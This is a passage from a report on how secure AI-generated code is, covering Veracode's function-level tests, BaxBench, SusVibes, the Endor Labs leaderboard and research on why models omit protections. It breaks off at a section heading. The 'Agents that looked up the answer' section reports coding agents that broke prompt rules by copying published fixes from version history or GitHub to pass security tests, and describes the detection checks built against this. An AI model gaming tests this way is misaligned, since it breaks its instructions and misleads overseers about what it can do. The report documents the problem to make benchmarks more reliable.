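If the October breakdowns are cumulative too, they understate what changed. Veracode had tested over 150 models by spring 2026. Adding 18 new models to 150 earlier ones would raise the cumulative average for cross-site scripting from 15.4% to 18% only if the new models passed about 40% of those tasks. The same calculation gives about 93% for cryptography, 94% for SQL injection and 14% for log injection. The four rates average 60%, close to the reported 62%. The calculation is rough, because rounding in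 the published figures shifts the cross-site scripting result by several points, but it removes most of the contradiction. It also suggests that the newest models improved substantially on cross-site scripting and hardly at all on log injection.

Scores for individual models fit this reading. In August 2026, between the two rounds, Veracode tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the July method. According to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, it passed 60% of the cross-site scripting tasks, up from 50% for GPT-5.5. Both scores are far above the 15% in the July breakdown. The July report had attributed failures on these tasks to an architectural limitation that more training data would not solve, which is hard to reconcile with a model that passes more than half of them. GPT-5.6 Sol was still markedly weak on log injection.

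The first report's baseline is also uncertain. It gave an average of 55% "across all models and all tasks", but small, medium and large models each averaged about 51%. Veracode must have calculated the 55% from different models or in a different way.

A change in the mix of models can also raise an average without any model getting better. The five best models in the July round already averaged 62%. But the lowest scores in the October round lay between 44% and 50%, according to Vonk, so that round did not include only strong models.

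The record is weaker evidence of progress than the average. Veracode's press release describes 73% as "breaking the previous high of 68%", but 68% was only the highest score in the July round. GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% a year earlier, which Veracode acknowledged in its July report, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 70% in August. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the gap between 72% and 73% is at most one task. A model that passes 58 tasks scores 72.5%, which can be rounded to either figure.

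Anthropic's Claude models caught up with OpenAI's within a year. In October 2025, Veracode scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, no better than earlier Claude models. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73%, a gain of roughly 18 tasks. OpenAI's best score went from 72% to 73% over the same period, with a dip in between. In spring 2026, Veracode found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 no better than the much older GPT-4.1, which had scored 59%.

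Veracode has a commercial interest in these results because a high failure rate helps it sell scanners. According to Vonk, Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-tier model combined with the company's scanner beats a top model without verification. The claims of a standstill therefore call for caution, while the reported improvement runs against Veracode's interest.

### Languages, model size and reasoning

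Pass rates are much lower for Java than for the other three languages. In July 2026, Veracode reported averages of 63% for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 30% for Java. The Java average had been 28.5% a year before and reached 31% in October 2026. If these averages are cumulative, recent models have improved on Java by more than the averages have. Many models do badly even at avoiding SQL injection in Java, though they usually avoid it in the other languages.

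A new model can improve in only one language. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 85% of the Python tasks, compared with 70% for GPT-5.5, but its JavaScript score stayed the same and its C# and Java scores did not rise. Veracode warns against reading the Python result as a general improvement in Python applications. Each language has only 20 tasks, so the 15-point rise is a difference of three tasks.

Model size has made little difference. In July 2026, models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and both smaller groups averaged 51%. By October, the largest group had reached 55%, while small models stayed at 51%. According to Vonk, this was the first time Veracode saw larger models score higher. These averages combine models from different developers and generations, and comparisons within a single family vary. In Veracode's October 2025 results, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's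 open-weight gpt-oss scored 65%, and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 57%. Two Qwen3 Coder models, with 30 billion and 480 billion parameters, both scored 50%. GPT-5 Mini scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.

Reasoning models, which generate intermediate text to work through a problem before answering, averaged 56% in the July 2026 report, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the accompanying press release, suggests that extended reasoning works as an internal code review. The difference was sharpest in the GPT-5 family, where the reasoning models GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano scored 72%, 70% and 65%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason first, scored 52%.

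None of this isolates the effect of reasoning, because reasoning models tend to be newer and developers may train them differently in other ways. Veracode suggests that OpenAI's scores may also reflect training on security tasks, and notes that OpenAI reports how well GPT-5 does in hacking competitions. A cleaner test would run one model on the same tasks with reasoning switched on and off.

Coding models did no better than general-purpose ones, averaging 51% against 52%. Veracode tested all the models without the tools that a coding agent can use to scan or test its work.

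### Why rates from different tests do not compare

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported on a test with much lower scores. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report gave four models 200 coding tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx, another company that sells application security tools, paid for the work but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, while an earlier generation had solved 44% to 61%. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the targeted flaw, so more than half of each model's working answers contained it.

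All four models also appear in Veracode's July 2026 round, where they scored between 51% and 68%. The two sets of results came out in the same month, so the models had no time to change and the difference must come from the tests.

The pass rate depends partly on which flaws a benchmark tests. Using the July 2026 averages, a version of Veracode's benchmark with only the SQL and cryptography tasks would give a pass rate of about 85%, while one with only cross-site scripting and log injection would give about 14%. Neither figure would be more correct than the published 56%, because Veracode weighted the flaws equally as a design choice, regardless of how often programmers write queries or log entries.

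The scores also count different things. Kabanov's requires working code, whereas Veracode's passes broken code as long as it compiles and lacks the flaw. Vallez and colleagues also did not test whether the code worked, and calculated their rate over valid completions. Blain and Noiseux counted flaws, and one program can contain several, so their total does not give the share of programs that were vulnerable. CodeQL, the checker used in both the Copilot study and its repetition, missed every flaw that Blain and Noiseux's solver confirmed. A lower vulnerability rate on another benchmark may therefore reflect easier tasks or a checker that misses more.

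Comparisons are more reliable when the tasks, prompts and checker all stay the same, as they do between models within one Veracode round. Even then, a lead of two or three percentage points may not carry over to another set of functions with the same four flaws. For a model that passes 56% of 80 tasks, the standard error is about 5.5 points if one treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones.

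## Security results on whole applications and repositories

A model that writes a whole application, or adds a feature to an existing one, has to decide who may use what, which inputs to distrust and where to put the checks. Most of these decisions have already been made when it is only asked to finish one function. In 2025, on a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities, the best coding agents wrote secure, working features for about one task in eight. By November 2026, the best agents did so for more than one in three. The improvement is hard to measure exactly because models have increasingly memorized the published fixes.

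### Web applications from scratch

In *BaxBench* (2025), a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and answers requests. The benchmark has 392 tasks, which pair each of 28 scenarios, describing what an application should do, with each of 14 frameworks, the libraries programmers use to build such servers.

One scenario is a calculator that receives an expression at the address `/compute` and returns the result, so a functional test can send `3 + 4 - 2` and expect 5. A shortcut in Python is to pass the text to `eval`, a built-in function that runs any Python expression it receives. This returns the right answer, but it also lets a visitor run commands on the server. Security experts wrote exploits for each scenario, and one for the calculator sends a print command instead of a sum.

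In the results published in 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working applications, at 62%. The smaller o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and withstood the exploits, at 35%. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working applications. Models did worse in less popular frameworks.

Those models are long superseded, but not every newer model does much better on function. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reached 65.9% on a selection of the tasks, which is only slightly higher. Exploits that von Arx and colleagues added later showed that the security figures are loose upper bounds.

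### Features in existing projects

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing software that already exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes for this kind of work, using mistakes that people had really made. Each task starts from a commit, a recorded change to a project's code, that fixed a known vulnerability. An automated pipeline then works backwards:

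1. It restores the version just before the fix, in which the feature exists and has the flaw.
2. A coding agent deletes the feature, including the flawed lines and enough code around them to leave a coherent gap.
3. A second agent writes a request for the missing feature in the style of an ordinary GitHub issue. It works from the vulnerable version, so it cannot leak the fix, and its instructions forbid any mention of security.
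4. A third agent compares the request with the secure version. If the secure version contains code that the request does not justify, the pipeline deletes a larger area and writes a new request.

The functional tests come from the project as it stood before the fix, and the security tests come from the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the tests gave the expected results on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets of tests, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both sets.

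One task, taken from the widely used Python web framework Django, is to write the function that checks a password against its stored, scrambled form. The check is deliberately slow. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the secure version runs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a function that returned immediately for these accounts. The function passed the functional tests, but an attacker who times the responses can tell these accounts from usernames that do not exist, and so learn which usernames are real.

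The pipeline began with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes and ended with 186 tasks from 100 Python projects, covering 79 CWE types. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. The reference solution to a task changes 175 lines on average. About 67 functional tests and three or four security tests check the result. An agent gets one attempt of up to 200 steps, during which it can run and revise its code.

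| Agent (works / works and secure) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working features, but only 22 of the 106 were secure. The insecure share of its working code, calculated from the pass rates, was 79.3% (1 − 11.8/57.0). SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest joint pass rate, solving 24 tasks securely, although far fewer of its features worked.

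Solving only the easier tasks may inflate a model's security rate, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the four models on tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure 30.4% of the time, Kimi K2's 22.0%, Gemini 3 Pro's 21.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 18.3%. These figures are weak evidence for a ranking because Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than 37 tasks with any agent.

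Larger changes also seem less likely to be secure. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced 87 working features on tasks whose reference solution changes one file, and 20 of them were secure. On tasks whose reference solution changes several files, 2 of its 19 working features were secure.

Human programmers first wrote every one of these features with the flaw, so they would have scored zero on the same security tests. The scores therefore do not establish that agents write less secure code than people do. They also do not strictly measure default security, because Zhao and colleagues gave the agents a light general reminder to consider security, although the feature requests leave it out. Stronger hints raised the joint pass rate by only about three points.

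SecureAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark, also builds its tasks from commits that fixed real vulnerabilities. According to Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it covers 11 CWE types, and its reference solutions change 42.5 lines on average, about a quarter as many as those in SusVibes. Like SusVibes, it tests whether the code works and includes changes that span several files.

### Agents that looked up the answer

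Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs a public leaderboard called the Agent Security League. It uses the first version of SusVibes, which had 200 tasks. Zhao and colleagues later checked every security test by hand and ended up with 186 tasks. Each leaderboard entry pairs a model with a harness (the software that lets the model read files and run commands), such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the code editor Cursor.

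Some entries scored suspiciously well in early 2026. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports a joint pass rate of 64% for SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a best result of 12.5% in the original study. Each task came with the project's full version history, including the commit that fixed the flaw, so the agent could print the secure code with two or three commands. The prompt forbade this, but Endor Labs confirmed that the agent did this in 163 of the 200 tasks. Excluding those solutions, the score was 1.5%.

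That figure is too low to be a fair estimate of the model's ability, because a removed solution counts as a failure even if the agent could have solved the task honestly. In a later run under stricter rules, the same model scored 8.4% in Claude Code.

When Endor Labs hid the version history, some agents downloaded the code from GitHub instead. In one case the result matched the published fix byte for byte. The company then added a detailed list of forbidden methods to the prompt and warned that an automated check would catch them. Detected copying became rare after that. The check flags suspicious commands in the agent's log, close resemblance to the published fix, and passes on tests that are nearly impossible to pass honestly. A language model reviews the flagged cases, and only confirmed ones lose credit.

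The nearly impossible tests were originally a defect. For example, the security test for a task from Jinja, a Python library for producing web pages, requires the error message "Spaces are not allowed". Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a check that rejected the malicious input and other inputs too, but it failed the test because its error message was worded differently. Endor Labs found 21 such tasks. It excludes them from the scores, which cover the remaining 179, and uses them to catch agents that copy.

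### Scores during 2026

In April, Compagna concluded that agents were getting better at writing code that works but not code that is secure. Results from the next few months made that conclusion out of date. The table combines a June copy of Endor Labs' leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with results from the company's later posts. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

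| Run or report | Harness and model | Works | Works and secure | Insecure share of working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 87% |
| March 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 65% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| June 2026 | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 60% |
| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
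| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| November 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

In the April report, 59 of the 179 tasks were solved securely by at least one of the 13 pairs. In September, Fable 5.1 alone solved 67 securely.

Small differences in this table mean little. Compagna puts the uncertainty of a score at two to three percentage points, and Endor Labs has revised scores after publishing them. The April report gave Codex with GPT-5.4 a joint pass rate of 17.3%, but the June table gives 21.8% for a run with the same date.

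The harness can also affect scores. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) attributes Claude Fable 5's score of 29% in Cursor to the harness, because the model had scored 19.6% with Claude Code, which put it in the middle of the table. But 16 of the Claude Code runs ended early without a complete record, and such failures could account for part of the gap.

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, considers only the working solutions. Of Fable 5.1's 156, 67 (42.9%) were secure, and GPT-6 Astra's share was almost the same at 41.5%. Haynes suggests that such close agreement between two companies' models points to a property of the problem. Fable 5.2's share two months later was 57%, which weakens that idea, although the removal of recalled solutions affects this figure. Either way, as Haynes points out, nobody can tell which 67 are secure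 without reviewing all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that review would cost $7,800, more than ten times the $672 cost of the run.

Progress also varies by type of flaw. In April, the agents did best on regular expressions, search patterns that can stall on crafted input. The best pairs solved half of those tasks, usually by replacing an unsafe pattern. On injection flaws, the largest category, the average joint pass rate was 5.9%. Models have largely stopped building SQL queries from strings, but the category also includes cross-site scripting, which is the most common weakness in the benchmark and which models also handle badly in single functions.

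Some of the newer successes required understanding the surrounding project. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The task was to make the error log readable over the network. The original programmers had served the log as a plain file, which bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves files, found the bypass and put the log behind the login. No other pair on the leaderboard had solved this task securely.

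### Fixes recalled from training

A model can also reproduce a fix from memory. The SusVibes tasks and their fixes come from public projects, so a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs counts such recall as cheating and removes confirmed cases from its scores, but in September it began publishing scores both with and without them.

| Model in Claude Code | Works and secure, recalled solutions kept | Works and secure, recalled solutions removed |
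| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

The top-ranked model depends on the rule. Compagna writes that Fable 5.1 keeps its lead after the adjustment, but on security it leads only because of the adjustment.

There is a good case for removing recalled solutions, because a programmer who wants a new feature needs code for which no published fix exists, and a remembered answer is weak evidence of how the model would do there. However, someone who asks for a feature the model remembers does get secure code, and removal scores the task as a failure even though the model might have solved it without the memory. Detecting recall also requires judgement. In 12 of Fable 5.1's 17 confirmed cases, the model recalled the structure of the fix and then implemented it differently. A model could also use a memory without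 leaving any trace in its log, so some recalled solutions probably remain in the adjusted scores.

Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published on November 16, 2026, reports that the company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the original fix, 46 more than for Fable 5.1. The joint pass rate was 36.9%, the same as the figure Endor Labs now gives for Fable 5.1. The reported share of working features fell from 87.2% to 64.8%, a drop of 40 tasks, and the additional removals could explain the whole decline. Fable 5.2 took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, compared with 7.2 for Fable 5.1. Recall may have contributed to the speed, but the model may also be more efficient.

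The unchanged security score is equally hard to interpret. Fable 5.2 may be no better than Fable 5.1 at working out a secure solution, or it may be better but have had fewer chances to show it on tasks it did not remember. Tasks based on vulnerabilities fixed after the model's training would help distinguish between these explanations.

### An independent run on some of the same tasks

Ilya Kabanov's Checkmarx-funded study drew part of its 200 tasks from SusVibes and the rest from the short snippets of CyberSecEval. The four models it tested had joint pass rates of 24% to 36%, compared with 14.5% to 24.0% for the same models in the League's June table. The snippets are probably one reason for Kabanov's higher rates, and the League's removal of copied and recalled solutions may be another.

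Kabanov also found that exposure to a flaw in training does not reliably stop a model from reproducing it. According to Lagonsin, the models reproduced vulnerabilities that had been publicly documented before their training. Skill at writing working code did not correspond to security either. On one of the two benchmarks, the model with the highest share of correct code ranked last for security. Similarly, in the League's June table, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the highest functional score, 84.9%, but came thirteenth of 21 on security.

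## Why models leave out protections nobody asked for

Researchers explain insecure defaults in four main ways: models learn from insecure code, their training rewards code that works whether or not it is safe, users leave security out of their requests, and some flaws show up only when someone traces data through a program. All four can be partly true. The evidence is uneven because outside researchers can easily change a request or the code around it, but can rarely retrain a large model to test a theory.

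### Insecure examples

A model that learns to predict public code also learns the bad practices in it. *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code* (Kharma, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 200 tasks in four languages. The models often used outdated methods, particularly in C++, and many did not use newer security features such as those in Java 17. Years of older code in the training data would produce this pattern. Training data may also explain why recent models are better at avoiding SQL injection, since Veracode guesses that modern training data contains fewer of these flaws.

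Neither source changed the training data. The closest experiment, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), changed the code in front of the model instead. It compared how often agents write secure code in real C and C++ projects when the existing code is secure and when it is not. Every agent did worse when the existing code was insecure, by between 25% and 49%. Asking the agents to follow the project's conventions widened the gap to between 39% and 55%. The experiment shows that agents copy insecure code they can see, but the claim that they do the same with code from training is an inference.

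Insecure examples in the training data cannot fully explain why models leave out protections, because the data also contains fixes, manuals and warnings. Models have largely stopped joining strings into queries when they write Python, even though old code that does this is still online. Something else must also affect whether models write secure code, such as how companies filter their data or what they do in later training.

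### Training that rewards working code

Part of that later training is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the score comes only from functional tests, a query built by joining strings scores as high as a parameterised one. Veracode argues that developers have worked harder on correctness than on security. In its first round of tests, recent models wrote code that almost always compiled but was only about as secure as earlier models' code.

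But a score that ignores security favours neither of the two queries. It can explain why security fails to improve along with function, but not why a model tends to write the unsafe version. The score would favour unsafe code only if protections sometimes lowered it, for instance when a strict input check rejects a legitimate test value.

The evidence on why models leave out protections nobody asked for is all indirect. Veracode, for example, guessed that security training explained OpenAI's high scores in 2025. Later training does not always make a model's code less secure. In Vallez and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models mostly wrote fewer vulnerable completions than their base versions.

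### Requirements left unstated

A developer can ask for a database query without saying how to build it, which leaves the choice to the model. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested what happens when other details are missing too. They wrote 165 Python tasks, each with four prompts of similar length. The best prompt reads like an expert engineer's specification, and the worst like a novice's request, with large gaps and some contradictions. None of the prompts mentions security. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered them. The table gives the share of working programs with a flaw.

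| Type of flaw | Precise prompt | Some gaps | Vague | Vague and contradictory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as cryptography | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection and related flaws | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

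Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "path of least resistance", in which a model that has to guess what the user wants takes the simplest route. For access control, the simplest route is to skip checks that the request doesn't describe, so a fuller description helps. For injection, the simplest route is to join strings, no matter how clear the request is.

This experiment varies the prompts deliberately, but it changes several things at once. The largest jumps come at the step to the worst prompts, which contradict themselves as well as omitting details. Fewer programs work at the lower levels, so the percentages cover different sets of programs. It is also hard to judge whether code has an access control flaw if the request doesn't specify who should have access. The missing rule then has to come from the checker, an automated comparison with experts' templates. A second evaluation,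 in which three language models voted, showed the same trend.

A prompt's failure to mention security doesn't fully explain why models leave out protections. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents stronger security hints, the agents' joint pass rates rose by only about three points.

### Where a value came from

Some protections are hard to apply because the need for them depends on code elsewhere. Here are two operations from a web application, each without and with protection:

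```python
page = "<p>Hello " + name + "</p>"
page = "<p>Hello " + html.escape(name) + "</p>"

log.warning("Failed login: " + name)
log.warning("Failed login: " + name.replace("\r", " ").replace("\n", " "))
```

The danger in the first pair is cross-site scripting. `html.escape` replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text, so a script in the name does not run. The danger in the second pair is log injection. A visitor might submit a name containing a line break followed by `Successful login: admin`, and anyone who reads the log would see a login that never happened. The protected version replaces line breaks with spaces.

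Each fix takes one line, but whether the program needs it depends on where `name` came from. If the program picked the name from its own fixed list, the unprotected versions are harmless. If a visitor sent it and it passed through three other functions on the way, a reader can't tell that from these lines. A programmer can use a parameterised query for every value with no drawback, and so doesn't need to know where the value came from.

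Veracode notes that a model may be unable to tell which variables carry user input, and doubts that models can trace data precisely through several functions even when all the code fits in their context. In its spring 2026 update, Veracode says that avoiding cross-site scripting and log injection requires such tracing, while the safe way to write database queries and encryption is a familiar pattern. Average pass rates are below 20% for the first two and above 80% for the other two.

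GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks but remained weak on log injection, which suggests that tracing where values come from isn't the only obstacle. A likely reason for the gap is that escaping text is a routine step in building a web page, so a model can apply it to every value without knowing where any of them came from. Cleaning values before logging them is much less common, so the model has to notice that a particular value needs it. If so, preventing cross-site scripting is partly a matter of following a common coding pattern, as with SQL injection, while preventing log injection still depends on recognizing where the value came from.

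The evidence for this explanation is a comparison of pass rates, not an experiment. Veracode also made the tasks harder by deliberately limiting the number of variable names that give away the answer. A more direct test would run the same tasks with and without a comment stating that the value came from a visitor. Even a model that cannot tell where a value came from could sanitize everything it logs as a precaution.

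### Typos, missing phrases and programming languages

Prompt changes unrelated to security can also make a model leave out a protection. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to CWEval prompts, replacing one letter, three letters or a whole token. They tested three open-weight models in five languages at temperature zero, so that a different answer would almost always be due to the change. In a task to unpack an archive, DeepSeek-Coder-33B's code for the original prompt checked that every file would stay inside the destination folder. When "otherwise," in the prompt became "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer.

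At most positions in a prompt, only a few of the 18 changes tried had any effect on security. Harmful changes outweighed helpful ones, especially for DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust of the three. A second experiment at temperature 0.8, with ten programs per prompt, gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues found much less sensitivity when they reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. For any type of flaw and level of detail, the three versions' rates differed by less than six percentage points. The two findings are compatible, because an average can stay steady while individual answers change in both directions. The archive example is also evidence against ignorance as an explanation, since the model wrote the check when the prompt had no typo.

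*The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) deleted one phrase at a time from 150 prompts, producing 4,320 variants for each of C, Java and Python. Three open-weight models wrote the programs, and CodeQL checked them. After the deletions, the share of Python programs flagged as vulnerable rose from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen 2.5, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene-V2. The paper's text describes the Python change as a fall, but its table shows a rise. In Java, the share rose clearly only for Athene-V2, from 5.5% to 9.6%.

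Up to 100% of the generated code was vulnerable after a deletion from a late sentence in a Python prompt, but the deletion may not be the cause. Cicalese and colleagues compared these variants with the average for all variants, not with the same prompts before the deletion. Only long prompts have a sixth or seventh sentence, and they may simply describe riskier programs. Long prompts also yield more variants, which could account for some of the overall rise. Some deletions are also more than rewordings, because they remove a condition or a word such as "valid" that indicated what to check.

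Programming language makes a large difference in every comparison, but the ranking of languages varies. On the unedited prompts, CodeQL flagged 37% to 41% of the Python programs, 6% to 10% of the Java programs and about 1% of the C programs. Kharma and colleagues, who used CodeQL and another analyser, SonarQube, found fewer problems in Python and Java than in C and C++. In Veracode's tests, Java does far worse than Python. These comparisons use different tasks, flaws and checkers. The 1% for C is especially doubtful because CodeQL did so badly compared with Blain and Noiseux's solver.

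### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

A model might write insecure code because it cannot recognise the flaw, or because it can but does not use that ability while writing. *TOSSS* (Damie, Ertan and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition separately. It paired real functions from before and after a security fix, showed each pair in random order and told the model to pick one, without mentioning security. Each of 14 models judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. The score is the share of secure choices, so guessing gives 0.5. In a second run, the prompt asked for the more secure version.

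| Model | C/C++ | Java | C/C++, security mentioned | Java, security mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 0.878 | 0.836 | 0.880 | 0.838 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.864 | 0.834 | 0.884 | 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Codestral 2508 | 0.680 | 0.646 | 0.608 | 0.580 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.548 | 0.588 |
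| Average of all 14 | 0.756 | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.770 |

A score of 0.866 overstates the share of flaws a model recognises, because guesses can also be correct. If a model picks correctly whenever it recognises the flaw and guesses otherwise, a score of s means it recognises a share 2s − 1 of the flaws, which is 73% for GPT-5.4 in C and C++ and about half for the average model. Mentioning security raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average, and it lowered Codestral's. This suggests that models choose wrongly mostly because they don't recognise the flaw, rather than because they don't consider security.

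The best models still recognise far more protections than they apply. In Endor Labs' tests, 65% of the working features that GPT-5.4 wrote were insecure. The comparison is rough, because Endor Labs used Python projects and because choosing a secure snippet is easier than writing one. The secure snippet already contains the missing check, and the model may have seen the published fix in training.

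Models can often find their own security flaws when asked to look for them. Blain and Noiseux took 89 of the programs in which their solver had confirmed a flaw and asked the models that wrote them for a security review. The models identified 70 of the programs (79%) as vulnerable. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, agents found their own flaws in 69.9% of reviews on average. They attributed the insecure choice to following existing code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, but the experiment with secure and insecure surrounding code supports this one.

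Blain and Noiseux's 89 programs were all vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, avoided this problem by showing five open-weight models the vulnerable and fixed versions of Python functions, one at a time. In 72% to 97% of cases, the model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict. These are older models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, and stronger ones probably do better. Even so, the result is reason to distrust detection rates from tests without safe code.

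*SoK* describes a "knowledge–actuation gap" between models' scores on secure-coding knowledge and their joint pass rates on CWEval and BaxBench. The gap overstates models' failure to apply what they know, because programs that do not work also lower the joint pass rate. *SoK* acknowledges that results on whole applications reflect general programming ability as well as security knowledge.

### Signals inside the model

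A model may compute more about a piece of code than its answers show. As it processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the code is vulnerable. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) is one of several papers reporting that such probes work.

Wiryadi trained probes on four types of flaw and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. The probes rated the vulnerable function as riskier than its fixed version in 61% to 67% of cases, against 50% for guessing. They did better than the models' written verdicts, but their advantage shrank when the model reasoned first and the researcher used its probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its final word. The remaining advantage was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

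Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found a much stronger signal in eight models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for vulnerable C functions (v̄) and for their fixed versions (s̄) and took the direction from one average to the other:

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

The direction d ranks a new pair with activations v (vulnerable) and s (secure) correctly if (v − s) · d > 0. In most layers, it ranked 87% to 88% of pairs correctly. When a probe scored functions one at a time, its best AUROC was only 0.648. AUROC is the probability that a random vulnerable sample scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

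The two results are compatible because programs differ from one another far more than a program differs from its patched version. They may also help explain why models do well at choosing between two snippets, a comparison they can't make when writing code with no second version available. The direction may partly track extra code rather than security, since security fixes often add a check. Wiryadi's preliminary probes also performed at chance on flaw types found mainly in C and C++.

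A signal that can be read from a model's activations might have no effect on what the model does. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They derived a security direction from pairs of secure and insecure snippets, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while the model chose between two such snippets. In the middle layers, adding the direction made the model pick the secure snippet more often, and subtracting it had a larger effect in favor of the insecure one. Adding or subtracting the direction can also change the code a model writes.

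Wendlinger and colleagues also conclude that models are often "aware" of a vulnerability while they write it. In their example, activations point strongly in the insecure direction at the tokens of a function that hashes passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm. But they measured the activations at tokens already in the text, so the signal may have appeared only after the model chose MD5.

Sternfeld and colleagues measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their probes predicted whether the program would be both working and secure with an average AUROC of about 0.70. The average was higher for flaws in handling input, such as SQL injection (0.753), than for flaws that depend on one setting, such as a weak algorithm or an unsafe file permission (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall shape of a function early, including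 whether it will have a validation step, but picks an algorithm only when it reaches that word. The probes may partly be predicting whether the code will work, because a broken program also counts as a failure. The comparison between the two groups of flaws also depends on how the researchers sorted them, which they did by hand.

One proposal is to run the same probes on a model before and after its later training. This could help show which flaws the model inherits from pretraining and which ones later training adds or removes.

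## Security instructions, retrieved examples and repair steps added around the model

The company behind a coding tool can add standing security instructions or examples of secure code to a user's request, and it can check the model's answer before the user sees it. The user still makes an ordinary request, and nobody retrains the model. Most of these methods also work on models whose weights are secret, because they only require sending text to the model and reading its reply.

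### Standing instructions

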